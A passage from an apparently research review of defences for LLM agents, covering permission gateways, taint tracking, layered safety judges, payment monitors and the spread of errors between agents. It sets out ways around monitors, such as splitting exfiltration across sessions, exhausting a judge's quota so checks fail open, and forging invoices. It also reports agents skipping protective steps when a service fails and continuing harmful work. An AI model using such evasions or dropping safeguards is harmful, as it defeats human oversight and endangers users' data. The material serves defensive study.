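Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded despite the defence. Twelve created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. In these 14 cases the user's task also required writing something, and the gateway could not distinguish the attacker's change from the user's because it sorts actions into broad types such as "write". The other four attacks deleted a file, and they succeeded because the list of prohibited pairs of actions did not include reading followed by deleting.

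Both problems look hard to remove completely, though Muruaga considers neither a core limitation. Narrower action types would distinguish a calendar entry from a file edit, but not the attacker's calendar entry from one the user requested. Banning deletion after reading would stop the four deletions, but it would also stop an agent from finding and deleting old drafts at a user's request. The list for office work already covered 100% of the prohibited outcomes by Muruaga's measure, yet it lacked the pair that would have stopped these deletions.

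Muruaga used InjecAgent, another public benchmark, to check whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's tool in each of 1,054 cases. With the full list of prohibited pairs, none of the 544 data-theft attacks succeeded, but 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks did. Those attacks need only one permitted action, so no ban on combinations applies. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of the data-theft attacks succeed and raised the success rate of direct-harm attacks to 82.0%.

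A third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, has 400 attack tools, of which 60 got past the full list. All 60 were of two types that export data, which the test's classifier had labelled "write" instead of "send external". With an incomplete list, the overall attack success rate rose from 15% to 80%.

### The cost and the gap between sessions

The defence also stopped some legitimate work. In 949 AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions, a figure that doesn't include the reviewer's time or mistakes. Banking had the largest drop when the gateway refused these actions, from 68.8% to 50.0%, while travel had no drop when approvals were available. Muruaga also ran Progent, another system that limits tool permissions,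 and again found no successful attacks and a similar share of completed tasks, so the loss of legitimate work doesn't seem specific to one design.

Muruaga then wrote attacks that exploit full knowledge of the defence. The gateway blocked 23 of 24 variants aimed at a prohibited outcome. The successful one read the confidential data in one session and sent it in another. Each session starts with an empty action history, so neither session's history contained both actions in the prohibited pair. An attacker needs somewhere to store the data between sessions, such as a file or the agent's long-term memory, and many useful agents have both. Closing this gap would require a history that tracks the data across sessions.

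The 609 insertions are also a fairly mild form of compromise. The attacker's action always comes right after the first legitimate call. A real attacker who controlled the model could mix harmful and harmless calls over many turns and learn from each refusal.

### Removing SentinelAgent's checks

Patil tested SentinelAgent on 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks. On its own, the check on API calls (the requests an agent makes to other software) caught 130 attacks (86.7%), and the check on output types caught 20 (13.3%). Together they caught all 150 and raised no false alarms in the 366 harmless scenarios.

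The API check caught 130 of the benchmark's 150 attacks, and the output check caught the other 20. If the output check fails, those 20 attacks get past the API check. The intent check with its original language model also caught 20 attacks, so if the API check fails, the intent and output checks together can catch at most 40. At least 110 of the 150 attacks (73%) would get past them, though some of SentinelAgent's other properties might stop a few.

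This result and Patil's theorem that evading one property opens at most one of eleven actions can both be true, because the theorem counts kinds of action and the benchmark counts attacks. Most of the benchmark's attacks use an unlisted API call, so the failure of one check exposes the system to most of them.

When Patil rewrote malicious requests in skilful, innocent-sounding language, the intent check alone caught only 3 of 23, or 13%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 5% and 32%. Further training of the check's language model on 190 examples of government delegation raised the catch rate to 88.3%. This figure comes from cross-validation, in which the model trains on most of the examples and is tested on the rest. The paper lists it beside the results for the 150 attacks, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives 88.3%. The figure therefore doesn't show how well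 the retrained check would catch deliberately paraphrased requests.

### Benchmarks written by the defence's author

Patil wrote both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges designing the attack categories so that the intent, API or output check could catch them. One category, for example, consists of permitted calls with forbidden outputs, which is what the output check looks for. A perfect score therefore shows that the checks work as designed, but not that real attacks fall into those categories. If the benchmark had included 50 attacks of the kind Patil concedes would get past all three checks, the catch rate would have been 75%.

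Patil ran several further tests, and SentinelAgent passed them all:

- 30 attacks by a tester who knew only the names of the permissions and one valid token, but not the lists of permitted calls and outputs
- 45 attacks on the way the software reads requests, using tricks such as disguised file paths, changed capital letters and old versions of an API
- 29 robustness checks with oversized messages, revoked tokens and very long delegation chains
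- 15 attacks in which a language model wrote the delegation requests, 10 of them with a live agent

These are useful tests of the prototype, because a rule such as "only listed calls" fails if a capital letter can bypass it. They don't test whether the lists themselves are safe. The paper calls the 45 attacks an "independent red team" but identifies no outside testers, and "independent" seems to refer to the choice of strategies. Patil agrees that a benchmark built by outside adversaries would be stronger evidence.

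*Parallax* shows another way a test can overstate how well a defence works. With its default settings, the system blocked 277 of 280 harmful calls and none of 50 legitimate ones. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 legitimate ones. The original rules had done worse, because they did not protect password files and system folders. After testing revealed these gaps, the developers added rules to cover them, along with 17 patterns for recognising attacks, and reported the improved score. Fixing the gaps was sensible, but a score on the test that revealed them is weak evidence of how well the system would block other attacks.

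Muruaga's evidence is stronger on this point because other researchers wrote the three public benchmarks. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Muruaga wrote separate rules for each domain and corrected unworkable ones before the final runs.

### Weakening a safeguard by degrees

Safeguards can also fail partly. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated this with 13 tasks, 12 tools and a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack available. They rated each harmful action from 0 to 10. Writing a false report scores 3, changing an industrial machine's setting scores 9, and sending confidential data outside scores 10.

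Safeguards that depend on the model's cooperation, such as warnings in its instructions, made no difference. Every attack succeeded, with an average harm of 10. With a gate that allows only the actions and details needed for the current task, attacks still got through in 23% of runs, but the average harm was 0.69 and no action scored 8 or more. Most of these attacks misused permitted actions, for example by putting a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

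The researchers then added taint tracking, which marks a session once the agent has read untrusted material, and sent most actions in marked sessions to a human reviewer. This reduced average harm to about 0.2. As they made the tracking less reliable, harm rose gradually, and when tracking failed completely, it returned to 0.69, the level with the gate alone.

Raising the threshold for human review made a failure of taint tracking more harmful. Reviewers had been checking every action rated 8 or above, whether or not taint tracking had marked it. To save them work, the researchers raised the threshold to 10 and relied on the marks to catch the rest. While tracking worked, severe actions occurred in under 2% of runs with either threshold. When tracking failed, the rate stayed at 1.7% with the old threshold but rose to 7.7% with the new one. The new threshold made human review depend on taint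 tracking, so a tracking failure weakened both safeguards.

With human review but no gate, severe actions occurred in every run because the simulated attacker kept asking until a reviewer made a mistake. Automatically refusing everything after one request for approval reduced the share of runs with severe actions to 17.3%.

Aljumaily and colleagues assumed the reviewers' error rates and the harm ratings, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact figures. They tested the gate with two real models, but not the taint tracking or human review. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs, and the gate let through 1.3%. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%.

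### When the protective service breaks

All these tests assume a hostile model or a check that is tricked into giving the wrong result. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with no malicious instruction, in which a protective service stops working and the agent looks for another way to finish its task.

Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. The scanner is unavailable, but the upload tool still works. The agent can wait, find another scanner, stop, or upload the report unscanned. An attacker might cause the outage just by using up a request quota that the scanner shares with other programs.

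The researchers gave seven models 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step, such as making a backup, scanning a file or checking access rights. Across the 756 runs, the services either worked normally, failed at random, or failed specifically at the protective step. The researchers judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and databases, not by the agent's own account.

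Agents dropped a protection and carried on in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) with targeted failures, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random failures. Part of this difference arises because more agents encountered the targeted failures. In 39 of these 50 runs (78%), the agent still completed its task, so a test or a company that judged agents only by task completion would have counted those runs as successes.

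The effect of a failure varied widely between models. Compared with normal operation, targeted failures raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its runs. GPT-4.1 mini never downgraded after a failure, but only because it skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. Across all models, a third of runs were unprotected even when every service worked.

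These rates include runs in which the agent never encountered the failure. In one condition of a follow-up experiment, only 11 of Qwen Plus's 36 runs encountered it, and the agent went on without protection in all 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro downgraded in 7 of 36 runs with one failure and in 20 of 36 with three, but Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Clearer information did not reliably help. In 68 runs, an agent continued to plan unprotected actions after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

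### Enforcing the protection at the action

These tasks were vulnerable because the scan was only an instruction to the agent, and the upload tool worked without it. Ma and colleagues therefore built ARGUS, which makes the scan a requirement of the upload. Before a file leaves, software outside the model checks for proof that a scanner has approved that exact content for that destination. If the scanner fails, the agent may use a different one, but it can't upload the file without approval. Editing the file after the scan invalidates the proof.

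The researchers ran four models 864 times in total under three arrangements: without ARGUS, with ARGUS only blocking unsafe actions, and with ARGUS also telling the agent how to meet the requirement. Of the 288 runs without ARGUS, 97 lost a protection. None of the 576 runs with ARGUS did. The researchers expected no losses with a gate that covers every route to an action, but the result does not show that a real deployment would have such a gate.

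During service failures, agents completed more tasks when ARGUS gave guidance as well as blocking actions. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance added. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The same safe alternatives were available in both arrangements, so some tasks went unfinished under blocking alone because agents didn't find those alternatives.

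Proof can also go out of date in other ways. In 112 scripted cases, the permission behind an approved plan changed, expired or became impossible to check before the final action. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier permission stopped none of these actions, while one that checked again immediately before acting stopped all 112.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check is unavailable, a system can either allow the action (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). The upload tool in the scanning example fails open, though nobody may have chosen that. Designers who choose deliberately usually compare the harm of wrongly allowing an action with the harm of wrongly refusing it. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps programmers from sending confidential data to a coding agent, blocks a message if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an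 unclear answer. It fails closed because a leak is irreversible, whereas an unnecessary block only inconveniences the programmer.

The harm possible after a safeguard fails can depend on its settings as well as its design. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a service that decides whether each tool call may run and stores the decision before answering. If no answer comes, the software on the agent's side either refuses the call (fails closed) or runs it and records that it ran without a decision (fails open). Shaw crashed the database, the decision service and a store of recent activity, and sent 17,810 calls. No call ran without a recorded approval if its role was set to enforce policy and fail closed. But Oathpost fails open by default, so an organisation that turns on enforcement without also setting it to fail closed loses this protection during an outage.

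An attacker may be able to cause the outage by flooding the service. Each Oathpost worker accepts 64 requests at once and rejects any more, which looks like an outage to the caller. If the role fails open, calls could then go through unchecked. Part of a check can also fail open while the rest continues. When the store of recent activity is unavailable, Oathpost treats its counts of recent calls as zero unless the role is set to enforce and fail closed. With the counts at zero, a rule against repeating an action too often stops working, although the service still responds.

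*Parallax* has a similar weakness, even though each of its checks blocks an action if the check crashes. One check is a language model with a default limit of 100 evaluations a day. After that, the system relies on its fixed rules and a classifier, which the paper describes as sufficient for safety. In the tests, however, the language model blocked 73 of the 280 attacks. An attacker who used up the daily limit might get some of those through.

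Failing closed, or blocking all actions when a safeguard fails, can itself cause harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, halts all actions if the control layer crashes, but warns that this can cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots directed by language models, authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or calling for help. All other actions wait until the gate works again. An attacker who disables the gate can still use the emergency actions, so they belong in the damage envelope. Stopping, for example, may be harmless for a robot crossing an empty warehouse, but not for one holding up a heavy load.

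## Experiments on whether layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real layers miss the same harmful actions. The test set has 1,119 agent actions from three collections, and a safeguard should block 560 of them. One layer is a set of 174 rules that match dangerous patterns in the text of a command. The other four are language models used as judges, three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI. Every layer assessed every action separately, so Yang could count how many harmful actions would get past any combination of layers.

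A layer could also send an action to a human for review. If that counts as a catch, the rules alone missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and Opus and Haiku alone each missed 10.5%. If the layers failed independently, 1.4% of the actions would get past both the rules and Opus, and 1.3%, or seven, actually did. For Haiku and Opus, independence predicts 1.1%, or about six actions, but 5.2%, or 29, got past both.

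### Counting layers by what they multiply

To compare stacks whose members differ in quality, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates).

If k independent layers each miss a share p, their joint miss rate is pᵏ and the formula gives k. For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two pairs work out as follows:

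- Rules and Opus: the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06.
- Haiku and Opus: the geometric mean is 0.105, so n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32.

The second judge therefore adds about a third as much as an independent layer of the same quality would. The table gives Yang's results for several stacks under both ways of counting a referral to a human.

| Stack | Missed of 560, referral counts as a catch | Equivalent layers | Missed of 560, referral counts as a miss | Equivalent layers |
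|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 | 14 | 2.03 |
| Rules + OpenAI judge | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |

If referrals count as misses, any two judges together are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus any one judge are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. If referrals count as catches, the ranges widen to 1.2–1.6 and 1.8–2.1.

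The measure can be misleading when one layer is very weak. Suppose a weak layer misses 86% of actions, a judge misses 10.5%, and the weak layer catches nothing that the judge misses. The pair then misses 10.5%, the same as the judge alone, yet the formula gives 1.87 layers. Yang therefore reports, for each stack, the value the formula would give if the layers' failures overlapped completely. This floor is 1.36 or lower for the pairs in the table, so the effect does not explain the gap between rules and judges.

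### How far the result for rules carries

The rules-and-Opus result closely matches the product rule partly because of the mix of actions. One collection consists of cloud, identity and software-build commands, which the standard rules do not cover. The rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, while Yang's figures imply that Opus missed one. On the other two collections, the rules missed 29 of 473 dangerous actions and Opus missed 58. Opus did better on the first collection and the rules did better on the other two, which reduced the number of actions that both missed.

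Applying the product rule separately within each collection predicts about four joint misses instead of eight. There were seven, and with so few cases the excess over four could be chance. Still, a company whose agent mostly runs one kind of command shouldn't assume that its rules and its judge fail independently. Haiku and Opus, by contrast, remained strongly associated after Yang allowed for the differences between collections.

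Yang's planned statistical test did not establish independence for any of the four pairs of rules and judge, so Yang concludes only that no coupling between them was detected. On 558 risky code snippets from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, pairs of rules and judge were about midway between complete overlap and independence. Pairs of judges were much closer to complete overlap.

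The contrast held when the models changed. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions. In a repeat, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21, but it wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Despite these differences, pairs of judges were again equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers when referrals counted as misses. Yang also found that the older Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Claude Opus 5, usually without warning, so a company may be running a different judge from the one it tested.

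### More judges and other vendors

Using judges from different companies helped little. With referrals counted as misses, pairs that included the OpenAI judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Anthropic judges. Yang had no record of which version of the OpenAI model produced the verdicts, but kept full records for a DeepSeek judge. Pairs of the DeepSeek judge and any other judge were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while the DeepSeek judge and the rules together were worth 1.83.

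Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern on a different task. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

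effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Under this formula, adding more models with the same correlation could never produce more than about 2.6 votes. A majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Pairs from different families were almost as correlated as pairs from the same family, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

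Effective votes measure the value of a majority vote, whereas Yang's formula applies to a stack in which any one layer can block. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, which Yang's formula converts to about 2.6 layers. Nine judges would thus give somewhat more protection if any one of them could block than if they decided by majority vote, but far less than nine independent layers would. Kohli's sentences are also quite different from agent actions, and human annotators disagreed on many of them too.

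### Improvements that add nothing

Yang found that how well a layer performs alone can be a poor guide to choosing which layer to add. Adding a pack of rules for cloud commands cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth. But no combination of rules and judge missed fewer actions than before, because the judges already caught every dangerous action that the new rules caught.

Yang's measure can also fall when the layers together miss no more than before. On the cloud collection, the upgrade lowered the value for rules plus Opus from 1.75 layers to 1.61, although the pair missed the same single action before and after. Because the rules had improved, the product rule predicted a lower joint miss rate, but the actual rate stayed the same. The joint miss rate itself is therefore a better measure for comparing two versions of a stack.

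Conversely, a second rule engine that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own still caught a few that three judges together had missed. Yang totalled these extra catches across all four possible groups of three judges, counting referrals as misses. The second engine added 9 catches, a fourth judge added 22 and the main rules added 86. The totals count some actions more than once, but they directly measure what a new layer adds to the existing ones, which is what a buyer wants to know.

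### When a referral counts as a catch

The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other layer. It was the most accurate judge if referrals count as catches, missing 1.4% of the actions, but it missed 9.8%, about the same as the other judges, if they count as misses. Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on how referrals were counted.

In another example from the table, all four judges together missed five actions when referrals counted as catches, fewer than the rules combined with any one Anthropic judge. When referrals counted as misses, the four judges missed 19, more than the rules combined with any single judge.

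The right count depends on what the reviewer does, and Yang's study had no reviewer. If a tired reviewer approves one in five of the dangerous actions that the OpenAI judge refers, the judge's effective miss rate is about 3.1%. If nobody is on duty and referred actions go ahead after a delay, the rate is 9.8%.

### Why judges miss the same actions

If judges miss the same actions because those actions are hard to judge, a more capable judge might help, but if the cause is a weakness all language models share, the system needs a check that doesn't rely on a language model.

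Yang scored the difficulty of each action by how many of the other layers missed it, then estimated how much of the judges' excess joint failure this score explained. The share ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%. It was higher when the score counted only the other judges than when it also counted the rules, because an action that gets past the rules' text patterns isn't necessarily hard for a language model. It also changed with how referrals were treated. Yang concludes that the share cannot be determined from the data, and that the part difficulty doesn't explain is not evidence of a shared weakness.

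Encoded or otherwise disguised commands got past two judges less often than plain commands did, although disguise might be expected to fool all the judges at once. This comparison is based on at most three joint misses, so it is only weak evidence that disguise doesn't make judges fail together.

Difficulty played a smaller role in Kohli's study, where it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall from independent voting on any of three datasets. Kohli measured difficulty by how much humans disagreed, so the contrast with Yang's higher estimates may mean that many of the same cases are hard for the models for reasons largely unrelated to what makes cases hard for people.

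Monitors sometimes fail together because none of them has the evidence it needs. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language-model monitors on leaks between customers of a shared system. A single run may show no sign that one customer's secret has influenced what another customer sees, but rerunning the system with a different secret and comparing the outputs reveals the leak. On the most clear-cut leaks, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the monitors averaged 60.9%. When asked to imagine a second run, the monitors scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, but applying the same rule to a real second run scored 90.0%. Adding more monitors that see only the same single run would be unlikely to close that gap.

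Replacing a judge with ordinary software may not make failures independent either, if language models write the software. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models looked more varied than programs from one model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

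### Layers under an attacker who adapts

The main limitation of Yang's figures is that no attacker adapted to the layers. The figures are averages over a fixed set of actions, but an attacker could keep sending one of the seven actions that pass both the rules and Opus.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* uses adaptive attacks, but on chatbots, not agents. Its stack has seven jailbreak defences, including a filter for improbable text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, and a separate guard model that classifies requests. For each of 100 harmful requests, a search program repeatedly rewrote the prompt to get past a given defence.

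The paper's first version, which Yang cites, found that failures were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs of defences, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. The two probes had the highest correlation, and attacks on both succeeded for 58% of requests, compared with a predicted 41%. The November 2026 revision reports a flaw in that work. Searches against different defences had shared random seeds, so two searches could follow the same path and succeed or fail together for that reason alone.

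With separate seeds, the correlations among the six defences other than the guard model ran from 0.49 to 0.65. The revision also adds a control, in which two independent runs of the attack against a model with no defences correlated at 0.62. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from that level. Differences in how easily the attack gets each harmful answer from the model accounted for 71% of the association on the main test model, Vicuna-7B, but only 34% on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily. The defences do not fail independently, but the experiment doesn't show that this is due to a weakness shared by any particular pair.

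The researchers also attacked whole stacks of defences. Without the guard model, 57.3% of attacks succeeded against the six remaining defences together, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone. If the stack failed only on requests where all six had failed separately, the rate would be 47.3%. The paper attributes this ten-point difference to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search may explain much of it. Two runs against an undefended model, each succeeding on 74% of requests and correlated at 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point drop occurs without any defence and is about as large as the gaps the paper reports for pairs of defences.

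In the first version, an attack on the assembled six-layer stack found no successful prompts, although the prediction was 19%. The two experiments differ in several respects, but a later result of 57.3% is a good reason to distrust a result of zero from a single search.

The strongest layer depended heavily on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the search program, which tried a median of 720 prompts per request, but 19% when a language model rewrote the requests, with only 24 tries. Adding layers also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83% of them, including 23 of the 100 that no single layer had refused.

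### Monitors that read different evidence

Much of the overlap between judges may come from giving them all the same text. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this with twelve small language models that check payments before an agent makes them. The models came from four families, and each of the three models in a family read a different source of evidence, such as the invoice, the company's vendor record or the supplier's portal.

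In a preliminary test and a second test on new data, attacks reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraud only by corrupting a source, and they affected only the monitors that read that source. A forged invoice could fool all four monitors that read it, whatever their model family. More capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern. Zanolini proposes requiring approvals from monitors that together read at least two sources. In the second test, this rule was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%.

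Attackers can also try to stop correct payments. All twelve monitors read the agent's written justification for the payment, so a false security warning placed there can reach every one of them. The small models often blocked the payment in response, while the three leading closed models did so in only one case.

Together, these two kinds of attack can defeat any approval rule. Suppose a forged invoice fools the four monitors that read it into approving a fraudulent payment, while the other eight refuse. Then suppose a payment is genuine, but a planted note fools those eight into refusing it, while the first four approve. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them can block the fraud and allow the genuine payment. More generally, let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that an attacker can fool into approving, and R any set that an attacker can fool into refusing.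 A rule that is always right exists only if A ∪ R ≠ M for every such pair.

The twelve monitors failed this test because, with one note optimised against Google's Gemma model, the only monitors that approved were those reading a single source. Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares payment fields and is unaffected by persuasive text, restored the condition for all the attacks Zanolini measured. An attacker who corrupts two sources at once could still get a fraudulent payment past the two-source rule. Someone who takes over an employee's account and requests a payment that matches every record could also do so, but Zanolini leaves this case outside the threat model.

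## Experiments on spread between agents and across fleets

A forged invoice that fools one monitor can mislead every agent that relies on the monitor's approval. How much harm a failure can cause therefore depends on who reads an agent's output as well as on what the agent is allowed to do.

### Valid permissions and corrupted data

Limits on each agent's permissions do not stop this kind of spread, because every agent involved acts within them. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studies a smart home in which a planning agent writes a schedule and an assistant reads it before sending commands to a lamp. A wrong entry in the schedule leads the assistant to send wrong commands, and the lamp accepts them because the assistant has permission to control it.

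Muruaga's theorem about blast radius still holds here because no agent gains authority. Authority passes only from an agent to those it delegates to, but data can reach any agent that reads it. If the planner is only allowed to write the schedule, Muruaga's formula gives it a blast radius of one file, but the harm from a wrong schedule also extends to the lamp and anything else the file's readers control.

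Attackers can use the same route. *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, Rui Yang and colleagues' review of 197 works, describes attacks in which honest specialist agents pass on an attacker's text until it reaches an agent with a powerful tool. A check on any one of those agents may find nothing wrong. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the whole system. It estimates how strongly each agent influences every other through messages, shared memory and tools, and raises an alarm when that influence grows and reinforces itself.

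### The branching model

A simple model gives the average size of a cascade. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure then leads to R others, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

The average is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. If a spending cap limits each failed agent to $500, the average loss at R = 0.9 is at most $5,000. This limits only the average, and some cascades will be much larger.

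If R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, but a particular cascade may still die out. For example, if each failure reaches ten agents and each of those has a 20% chance of failing, R is 2 and about 16% of cascades die out on their own.

R is the number of agents a failure reaches multiplied by the chance that each one fails as a result. Making agents harder to fool may therefore achieve little if they also become better connected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on AI trading systems, considers a forum where every agent reads every post. With more than ten agents on such a forum, R exceeds 1 even for the most resistant model the paper compares. This implies that each agent using that model has roughly a one in ten chance of failing when it reads an attack.

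*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the model to agents that create other agents. Here R counts only the new agents that inherit authority, averaged per agent that has it. If each agent with authority creates five helpers in a sandbox and each helper has a 10% chance of receiving authority, R is 0.5. An average of two agents then have authority, including the first, however many sandboxed helpers there are.

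### Where agent networks depart from the model

The formula assumes that failures spread independently, that conditions stay the same and that plenty of unaffected agents always remain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several ways real fleets violate these assumptions: agents share services and credentials, their number is limited, their connections change and defenders respond. The formula is too pessimistic for a fleet of twelve agents, for example, because a cascade soon runs out of agents to affect. A shared credential makes it too optimistic, because one theft can compromise many agents at once.

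Designers may also not know which agents can reach one another. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined public software for running agents on separate test tasks. One tool placed each agent in its own container but connected the containers to the same default network. The researchers sent three newly generated markers from one container to another, and all three arrived. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer.

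Malicious text can also spread between agents through ordinary documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not message one another, but whose users exchanged files. The text started in one file and spread through the assistants' memories and the new files they wrote. In larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps. The main version of the attack needed assistants to send files to an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing connections would block that version.

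R also does not depend on how often a first failure occurs. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 scenarios, either as normal tasks or with a record of harmful work already under way. Across four model setups, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of tasks with the harmful record. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harm. A company that tested only normal tasks would conclude that its agents were safe. The researchers inserted the harmful records themselves, so the experiment measures one step of a cascade and does not show a cascade spreading by itself.

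### How errors grow with the shape of the network

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how one false statement spreads through a team of agents. In each round, an agent that reads an affected agent adopts the error with probability β, and an affected agent drops it with probability δ. The matrix A records which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly these connections feed back into one another. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is k.

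While few agents are affected, the model multiplies their number by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. The error therefore grows if:

βρ(A) > δ.

For a network where agents broadcast to one another, the researchers fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With five agents who all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, so the number of affected agents would initially multiply by about 2.5 each round. The fitted δ was no higher than 0.025 in any of the four network shapes, so agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it.

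However, the condition can miss a dangerous network. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, nothing feeds back, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. An error at the start can still pass all the way down the chain. Xie and colleagues present the condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated measure of risk.

To test the spread itself, they planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. They ran this on six common frameworks for agent teams:

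- In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time.
- In star-shaped teams, where one agent coordinates the rest, it jumped to the workers as soon as the coordinator adopted it.
- In broadcast networks, it reached nearly everyone within three rounds.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up with the error, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work. In star-shaped teams, an error planted in the coordinator reached 100% of agents in both frameworks tested, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other. Narrowing the coordinator's sources of information should therefore reduce how far errors spread much more than narrowing a worker's.

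The researchers also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Their evidence is that polluted work before a correction rose from 1.0 rounds to 3.9 when they delayed the correction from step 2 to step 6. An increase is nearly inevitable, because agents do more work before a later correction. The result shows that delay leaves more to clean up, but not that agents resist correction more strongly.

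### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' defence sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it either marks the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence.

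The table compares three settings against agents that review their own work and against two existing defences, AGrail and a control-flow guard. The figures are averages over three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim.

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Final result usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
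| New defence, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| New defence, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| New defence, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results free of the error, mainly by preventing the team from producing anything usable. The new defence avoided this, but its averages include plainly worded false claims, which rarely succeeded even without protection. On the framework LangGraph, the fastest setting protected only 58.3% of runs when attackers presented the claim as company policy, and all three settings protected 76.7% when attackers presented it as an urgent security fix. The checks also relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built, and a company may have no equivalent for its own facts.

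Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. With blocking switched off, 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

### Copying a colleague's cheat

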